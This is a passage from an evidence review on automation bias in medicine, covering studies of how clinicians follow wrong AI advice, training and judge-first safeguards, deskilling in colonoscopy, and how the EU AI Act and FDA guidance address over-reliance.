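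Such a trial would have to be larger than the one in Pakistan, in which Qazi and colleagues estimated the gap from 44 physicians with a standard error of about 2.9 points. A trial with the same precision per physician would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting that training had cut the gap from 21 points to 14. Giving every physician both kinds of advice might reduce that number, because each would serve partly as their own comparison.

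### A lecture, a video and a tutorial

None of the studies of teaching described below meets that standard, though some come closer than others.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted the chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the chatbot had influenced their reasoning. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change.

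The students who started with the least accurate lists gained most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some might have done better on a second attempt without any chatbot. The 26 students who got worse, 14% of the class, are more relevant to whether a lecture protects students. But every student had heard the lecture, so nobody knows whether more, fewer or the same number would have got worse without it.

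Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students could not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. Their evidence is that students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than those who stayed the same did. The conclusion seems too strong. A student who reorders her list because of a chatbot will report that it influenced her, whether the list got better or worse. The students would have to be asked whether they thought the chatbot was right to find out whether they could tell helpful influence from harmful.

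The 2023 mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned people to different teaching, which consisted only of a video. The videos, presented by experts in medical AI and imaging informatics, made no significant difference to diagnostic errors.

Across the project, radiologists chose the correct category for 78% of breasts when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Each group received wrong advice only about 100 times, so the difference between two groups would have a standard error of at least six percentage points. If the video on pitfalls had raised accuracy after wrong advice from 28% to 38%, the experiment would probably not have detected the improvement.

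Overall, the radiologists in the experiment were right for 64% of breasts, and the AI for 73%. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. A video that made them disagree more often would probably have lowered their accuracy, unless they also learned when to disagree.

The details offer weak evidence of such a downside. Radiologists sometimes overruled correct AI advice by choosing a lower category, an error that can leave a cancer untreated. Radiologists who had not seen the positive video made 96% of these errors. But only one of the project's seven groups saw that video, so the others would have made about 86% of the errors even if the video had no effect.

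A 2024 simulated-use study, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, compared types of onboarding tutorial, which introduce users to a new system before they start using it. Radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans before and after seeing the AI's findings. The type of tutorial made no significant difference to their assessments. The radiologists changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output, so there was little for a tutorial to improve. Because the study compared tutorials only with each other, it can't show how either compares with having none.

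There may be a completed or ongoing trial that randomly assigns clinicians to a full AI literacy course and then tests them with right and wrong advice. Until results from such a trial are available, the evidence for or against these courses is indirect, and some of the most useful comes from outside medicine.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have asked whether people learn more from being told that a machine can fail or from seeing it fail. A group in Berlin tested this with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed on screen for ten seconds.

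*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes one of the group's experiments, in which the researchers trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly on all ten practice faults. For the others, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit which faults they had overlooked.

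In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had met missed alarms during practice. After this single real failure, the students who had only heard the warning caught up. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of them missed it, compared with 18% of the other group.

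For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each group. In automation bias terms, practice with missed alarms had reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission.

The same laboratory had earlier tested the opposite kind of failure by exposing trainees to wrong diagnoses. According to Bahner and colleagues, those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were no more watchful than the others when the aid was silent. They seem to have learned to distrust one function of the aid rather than the whole aid. The exposure improved checking, which is not the same as reducing the number of people who follow a wrong diagnosis.

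A larger experiment in 2010, reported in *Misuse of automation* by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, provides evidence on that outcome. In it, 88 engineering students ran the same kind of system, again after a warning to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end.

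Nine of the 44 students who had not encountered an earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The confidence interval for this 16 percentage point difference is roughly 3 to 29, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had encountered an early failure called up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's advice, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to do so.

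The failure happened unannounced during the work, not in a course, and the final test came within a couple of hours. This is still the most encouraging result for anyone designing practice sessions. Together, the experiments suggest that people who meet a particular kind of error learn to look for that kind. A radiologist who practised only on scans where the AI had missed a cancer might search unmarked areas more carefully but still accept false marks. A course would need examples of both errors and, as Bahner and colleagues recommend, of failures in every other function that can go wrong.

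More checking does not always lead to the right conclusion. In the 2008 experiment, about one in five of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it. In the 2010 experiment, five of the eleven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had done so. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned those five, four seemed to have called up the readings without properly taking them in. All of these people would count as careful under a training course that teaches a checking routine, or software that tracks whether someone has opened the right images.

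These results may not fully apply to medicine. The operators could use their readings to prove the aid wrong, but a radiologist who takes a second look at a shadow on a mammogram may remain as unsure as before. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, trust in the aid recovered slowly after the first failure and never reached the level of the students who had not seen one. If an AI is usually right, a course made up mostly of its failures could therefore lead clinicians to rely on it too little.

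### Can experience alone teach?

Two 2026 experiments with physicians cast doubt on whether clinicians can learn an AI's weaknesses just by using it, without a course, even if one real failure can teach an operator what a warning does not.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an online platform to recruit people who worked as doctors, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

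The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

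The table gives the average number of patients who got the drug and the number of recoveries a typical physician would have seen, calculated from that average.

| | Effective drug: "high" | Effective drug: "low" | Useless drug: "high" | Useless drug: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, of 30 | 27 | 17 | 23 | 11 |
| Treated patients who recovered | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Untreated patients who recovered | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
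| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and so produced evidence that seemed to support the labels. With the effective drug, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because the physicians had given the drug to more of the "high" patients. Among treated patients, the recovery rate was 70% in both groups, but only a physician who compared the treated patients separately would have seen this.

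With the useless drug, about 21 patients recovered in each group, so the totals did not support the labels. But a physician who remembered the patients who took the drug and got better would have had twice as many examples in the "high" group. She would also have left only six or seven "high" patients untreated, too few to notice that they were doing just as well. This fits Vinas and colleagues' finding that physicians who gave the useless drug more often thought it was more effective, although the correlation can't show which caused the other.

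The physicians' average rating of the effective drug was almost exactly right for "low" patients but too high for the others. The physicians still withheld the drug from nearly half of the "low" patients, who would have benefited as much as the others, so a reasonably accurate belief about the drug did not prevent unequal treatment.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This justifies the prescribing better than the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also included neither a group without labels nor a group whose labels came from a human source. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern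 in lay people when the labels were not presented as the work of an AI, so people may have difficulty learning from evidence that contradicts any classification.

The contrast with the spacecraft simulation suggests that people learn from experience when they can see the result of each mistake. In the simulation, a wrong diagnosis led to a failed repair, and the alarm stayed red. In the drug experiments, some treated patients failed to recover and some untreated ones got better, so participants could tell that the labels were wrong only by keeping count of outcomes across patients.

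Many medical AI errors are closer to the second kind, and they are even harder to notice in real practice. If an AI wrongly marks a scan as normal and the radiologist agrees, nobody orders a biopsy, and the cancer may be found only years later at another hospital. The physicians in the experiments learned every outcome immediately, including those of the patients they left untreated, and most still did not correct the AI.

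Familiarity with AI tools did not clearly help the mammogram readers either. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found almost identical average errors among radiologists with low and high experience of such tools (0.05 and 0.06 categories). Errors in opposite directions must cancel out in these averages, since radiologists chose the wrong category 36% of the time. The averages therefore show that neither group leaned further towards overdiagnosis than the other, but one group could still have made more mistakes.

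In a course, unlike in clinical practice, teachers can choose cases whose answers they know, include the system's typical false alarms and misses, and give feedback within seconds. They can also show a clinician the totals for 200 past patients, which would have shown immediately that the labels were meaningless.

### Supervising trainees who use AI

Medical students and residents learn much of their medicine from supervisors who question them about their patients, and some teachers now want to use those conversations to teach about AI. The need seems greatest among beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none.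 The students' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The trial did not test any teaching.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 commentary, compares that trial with a study that had more favourable results, in which students used diagnostic AI under senior clinicians, and suggests that supervision may explain the difference. However, the second study relied on students' own reports of their AI literacy and critical thinking, which may not reflect whether they catch more errors.

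The most detailed proposal for such supervision is DEFT-AI, which Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) set out in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. Hill's teaching slides, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, describe what the supervisor does at each step. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about the patient with diabetes and a red, painful leg, and the chatbot answers that the patient has a skin infection.

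1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks for the resident's own reasoning and for the questions she typed into the chatbot, to separate her thinking from its output. She might find that the resident never mentioned the patient's recent surgery.
2. Evidence: the supervisor asks what supports a skin infection and what counts against it. She also asks whether the resident read the sources that the chatbot cited or looked anything up independently.
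3. Feedback: the resident considers where her reasoning differed from the chatbot's, and which of them was right.
4. Teaching: the supervisor explains the clinical point (surgery raises the risk of a blood clot) together with the point about AI (a chatbot can't weigh a fact that nobody gave it).
5. AI recommendation: the supervisor advises the resident on how to use such tools safely from then on.

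Teachers have adopted the method quickly. UCSF has a teaching resource on it, *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, and a handout from AAAAI (2026), the American specialty society for allergy and immunology, recommends it to those who supervise fellows. The handout presents the method as a defence against automation bias, the loss of skills, and trainees' failure to acquire skills because the AI was always there.

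DEFT-AI's effect on errors appears to be untested. Medical Brief describes it as a conceptual framework based on more than 70 earlier publications on education, cognitive science and human-AI interaction. Parts of it resemble methods with some support. For example, trainees list the evidence for and against a diagnosis, as doctors do in guided reflection, which modestly improved accuracy in trials without AI. But in most of those trials, doctors reflected on a case while being tested on it, whereas DEFT-AI is meant to change what trainees later do on their own.

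While the supervisor is present, her questions work much like a forcing function, because the resident can't finish presenting the patient without answering them. A resident working alone at night has only the habit of asking those questions, if one has formed. A trial would therefore have to assess trainees' unsupervised decisions. If it counted errors on supervised cases, the method would also get credit for every mistake the supervisor caught herself.

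## Evidence from simulated consultations and routine care

In most experiments so far, clinicians reviewed a written case, an image or a recording and had nothing else to do. At work, the patient is talking, a nurse may disagree and other patients are waiting. Few researchers have studied AI advice under such conditions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and only two reported agreement with wrong advice as a measure of over-reliance. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, so smaller hospital studies may exist.

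Two recent simulations resemble clinical practice more closely than vignettes do. In one, physicians could question a patient, and in the other, they worked on a hospital ward with a nurse.

### A wrong diagnosis on the screen

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations over the internet with patients played by a language model. The researchers had picked cases that were hard to diagnose. A separate AI, the copilot, listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses and further questions. In 140 of the 260 consultations, assigned at random, the physician could see these suggestions while the patient was still talking. In the other 120, the copilot still made suggestions, but the physician never saw them.

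Those hidden suggestions provide a baseline that most studies of over-reliance lack. The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the copilot's.

| Copilot's diagnosis | Physician saw it | Physician did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When the copilot's advice was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they saw the advice and in 40% if they did not (right-hand column). The copilot had only the information that the physician got from the patient, so a question the physician failed to ask could mislead them both. Seeing the advice can therefore explain at most about 16 percentage points of the 57%. After adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases, the difference was 17 points (confidence interval −3 to 37, p = 0.09), which is compatible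 with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

When the copilot was right, seeing its diagnosis raised physicians' agreement with it by 18 points. On these figures, physicians gave its advice about the same weight whether it was right or wrong, and they gained overall because it was right in 62% of consultations.

Agreeing with a wrong suggestion does harm only if the physician would otherwise have been right, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of how often that happened. Physicians who saw the suggestions made 79 correct first diagnoses. In 73 of these they agreed with a correct suggestion, which leaves at most 6 correct diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the suggestion was wrong. When suggestions were hidden, the same subtraction leaves at most 14 correct diagnoses in the 47 consultations where the suggestion was wrong. If the true counts are close to these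 maximums, seeing wrong advice cut correct first diagnoses from about 30% to 12%. This is an after-the-fact calculation from small numbers, but the result is more worrying than that of the comparison the researchers tested.

The copilot did help physicians overall. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without it. The physicians without it could not look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the copilot. The gain seemed to come from the hard cases, while on the easiest quarter physicians did about eight points worse with the copilot. The researchers had ranked difficulty by how physicians did without it, which exaggerates both effects. For example, a case that unaided physicians got right by luck would look easy, and the copilot would look harmful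 on it.

The suggestions appeared before the physician had settled on a diagnosis (the AI-first order). The study measured the problem but did not test a remedy.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 38 intensive care physicians worked, one at a time, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and only then saw the doses that an AI supposedly recommended. For two patients, the researchers had made the AI's doses dangerously high or low. The physician could then revise the prescription or ask for a senior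 opinion, and finally had to say whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. In about six of the 76 unsafe cases, the physician neither stopped the dose nor asked for a senior opinion.

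The physicians did much better than participants in the heart-sound trial, where those who judged first still ended up agreeing with wrong advice in almost half of the last ten cases. The most likely reason is that the unsafe doses looked wrong. In one case, the AI recommended a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A verdict of "abnormal" on a heart sound gives no such clue. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses because nobody knows the ideal ones in sepsis, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped. The physicians also knew that the AI had not yet been tested prospectively, and they were under no time pressure.

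Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians give some idea of how they caught the errors. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have recognised an unsafe dose from what they already knew. Choosing their own dose first may have helped, but the study can't show this because every physician did so.

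Physicians who rejected an unsafe dose sometimes still moved their own dose towards it. They changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The weight of advice, which adjusts for how far the AI's dose was from the physician's first choice, did not differ significantly between unsafe and safe advice.

Colleagues mostly helped. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice, and junior physicians asked for one far more often than senior ones. The nurse had a weaker, harmful influence. In one unsafe case per physician, she followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

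Stopping 29% of safe advice would matter more in a real unit, where most advice would presumably be safe. If 5 in 100 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who stopped advice at the same rates would stop about 4 unsafe recommendations and 28 safe ones. That could still be acceptable in sepsis, since the physician's own dose may be just as good as the AI's. It would not be worthwhile for a task where the AI was usually better than the physician.

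### Reading mammograms before the marks appear

Radiologists have used a judge-first rule in routine work for decades. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious spots on a mammogram. When CAD is used as a second reader, the radiologist examines the images unaided, then switches on the marks and looks again. When it is used as a concurrent reader, she sees the marks from the start. These are still the two main ways of using AI for chest scans, according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging.

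In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one sets came from women whose cancer was diagnosed only after a screening had found nothing. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings of these sets with CAD and 32% without it. For women without cancer, they recommended recall in 24% of readings with CAD and 17% without it. In total, there were 58 more correct detections and 118 more unnecessary recalls with CAD. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, there would be far more unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found.

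The pattern fits the expected effect of a second-reader rule. If a radiologist may add findings after seeing the program's marks but may not withdraw her own, a missing mark can't lead her to dismiss a cancer she has already seen. The rule therefore protects against errors of omission, but much less against false marks, and this program marked something in 82% of the cases without cancer.

It is less clear how the second-reader rule compares with showing the marks at once, because direct comparisons in mammography are hard to find. For chest CT, the European guide calls the evidence limited and mixed, but several studies found that radiologists were faster with concurrent marks and performed only minimally worse. A 2014 mammography test, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, compared reading with and without CAD. One group of readers took 104 minutes per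 set of images with CAD and 127 without, and accuracy changed little. A true second reading includes an unaided reading and can't be shorter than it, so these readers probably either saw the marks early or had become faster with practice.

The clearest figures on time come from *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, in which radiographers rather than software marked the nodules. Four radiologists in a British lung screening trial read CT scans either unaided or with these marks. With the marks, they found 91% of nodules instead of 78%, but false detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Average reading time fell from 9.1 minutes to 7.2. A radiologist who had to finish an unaided reading first would lose that saving of 1.9 minutes, or almost an hour over 30 scans, and would still have to review the marks.

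In *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*, Dayanandan and Lall (2025) make the same objection to forcing functions in general. They argue that requiring independent judgement and delaying advice remove the efficiency that would justify buying the AI, especially when radiologists are already highly accurate. They did not measure this loss, and it may not matter to a hospital that buys an AI to catch missed cancers rather than to save time.

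Breast screening with current AI has moved away from requiring an unaided reading. In the Swedish trial, the software sorted examinations by risk, and one radiologist instead of two read most of them, aided by the software's findings. Sánchez reports that this reduced the number of readings by 44%. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI hadn't marked them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds, but there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers (81% against 74%), with no loss of specificity.

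This is the best available evidence on whether AI advice harms patients in routine screening, and it is reassuring. But it compares two whole programmes, so some radiologists may still have missed cancers they would have found alone, with those misses offset by other cancers found with the AI's help.

### Repeated prompts and shortcuts

After a few months, clinicians may start clicking through a prompt that at first made them think. Most trials of forcing functions lasted a single session, so they can't show whether this happens. One reason to expect it is that clinicians have long clicked through pop-up warnings in prescribing software.

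The more often a prompt is pointless, the sooner clinicians are likely to stop reading it. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff handled about eight alerts for each real case it flagged. If each alert had required a two-minute written assessment, staff would have spent about 17 minutes per real case, mostly on false alarms. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a prompt attached to its alerts would not have helped those patients.

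Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, asked six spine specialists about a gentler kind of prompt. They copied a program the specialists already used to predict how well treatments for back pain would work, and added questions such as whether the prediction had changed the clinician's first judgement. The specialists mostly thought the questions would not help them reflect, because they already considered such things as earlier surgery. Some thought reminders could help at the end of the day, when they were less focused, or could help novices who might otherwise just accept the prediction. They wanted questions to fit the case and not be too demanding.

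Six opinions about a prototype provide little evidence about errors, but they point to a difficulty for designers. A fixed question that suits every patient will usually concern something an experienced clinician has already checked, and tailoring the question to each patient requires software that can identify what the clinician might have missed.

Clinicians can also bypass a forced step. With a judge-first screen, the quickest way to see the AI's answer is to enter "normal" for every scan and correct the entry afterwards. The software would then record first judgements that the clinicians had not made. Even in the one-hour trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors in the judge-first group did not always enter their own answers first. A hospital could look for first answers that arrive within a second or two, or that are nearly always "normal". Researchers may have studied such shortcuts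 with other hospital software, but how common they would be with AI advice is unknown.

### Skill without the AI

Deliberate checking works only if the clinician can still do the task alone. In a 2025 study that Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the live video during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They counted only colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists had done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by six percentage points.

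A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

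| Endoscopists | Detection before AI | Unaided detection afterwards | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means endoscopists detected less after using AI than before. The inexperienced Norwegians' detection rate rose to 39.5% with the AI, but it helped them only while it was on. They neither lost skill nor clearly learned from it. Their overall rate was higher afterwards mainly because the three endoscopists with the lowest initial rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The odds ratio, which adjusts for who did each colonoscopy, shows almost no change.

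The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced endoscopists, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm. In an earlier randomised trial, much of the AI's benefit came from small adenomas, so these may be the ones endoscopists stop noticing without it. The inexperienced group spent about two years in the study, long enough for improvement from ordinary practice to hide some loss of skill.

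The Polish study is also limited because neither the endoscopists nor the periods were randomised, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. A real loss of skill is plausible, but neither study shows how large it is or whether it lasts.

Having clinicians judge each case before they see the AI's advice might preserve their skill, since they would practise the unaided task every time. No trial appears to have tested this. The approach would be awkward in colonoscopy, where the AI analyses live video, because the endoscopist would have to inspect each stretch of bowel twice. A department could instead switch the AI off for some sessions. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unassisted performance, which would at least reveal a decline.

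### No test against real errors

No published study appears to have tested a forcing function or training programme in routine care by counting how often clinicians followed an AI's real mistakes. The second-reader rule has long been in use, but the tests described above used selected images and did not isolate the effect of judging an image before seeing the AI's advice. The Swedish trial followed real patients, but it compared AI with no AI rather than comparing ways to guard against AI errors.

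Such an evaluation would need to be large, because a good AI makes few mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians give the same wrong answer in 30% of those. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%, researchers would need about 290 cases of wrong advice in each group, which means about 5,800 patients per group. They would need still more patients to allow for similarities between cases read by the same clinician. A screening programme the size of the Swedish trial could provide enough patients. The researchers would also have to wait for biopsies and later cancers to show when the AI had been wrong.

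### What the rules assume

Regulators have already acted without this evidence. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee such a system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Suppliers must also enable them to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

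The duty of awareness rests on the same idea as bias training, but awareness is only the first of the steps that Wilson and Brekke described. Article 14 also asks for suitable interface tools and for safeguards built into the system where technically feasible. A supplier could therefore choose a screen that has clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, but Article 14 does not require one. It makes separate checks by two people compulsory only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

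A 2026 amendment delayed these duties for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The EU's medical device regulation has no human oversight requirement, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. A separate proposal would have largely removed medical devices from the AI Act, but lawmakers left it out of the amendment they agreed in May 2026.

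The Act's other relevant duty, on AI literacy, relies entirely on training and already applies to hospitals as well as suppliers. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that stricter obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that organisations need not use a standard course, obtain certificates or guarantee any individual's level of literacy, though it recommends keeping records of what they do. A hospital can therefore comply by running a course that has no effect on how often its staff follow wrong advice.

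In England, negligence claims may influence clinicians sooner. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by the ethicist Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body that handles claims against the NHS has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Recording the reason would become a cognitive forcing function if the software required it. But the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that clinicians might then find it safer to agree with the AI.

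The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't directly rely on either bias training or cognitive forcing functions. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, interprets a law that exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. One condition for exemption is that a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't qualify.

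*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley's account of the 6 January version, reports that the FDA now discusses automation bias under this condition and cites only a 2004 aeronautics article to support its concern. The FDA also no longer requires exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. A program can now present a single answer if it also shows the basis for it, although a single answer gives the clinician less reason to consider alternatives.

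The exemption requires software to make a review possible, but it doesn't require the clinician to do one. That could work where checking is quick, as it was in the maze experiments. In medicine, heat maps restored little of the accuracy lost to biased advice, and supporting citations were associated with greater acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions generally remains a regulated device because the FDA considers that clinicians may not have time to review its advice independently. The guidance does not specify when a decision counts as time-critical.
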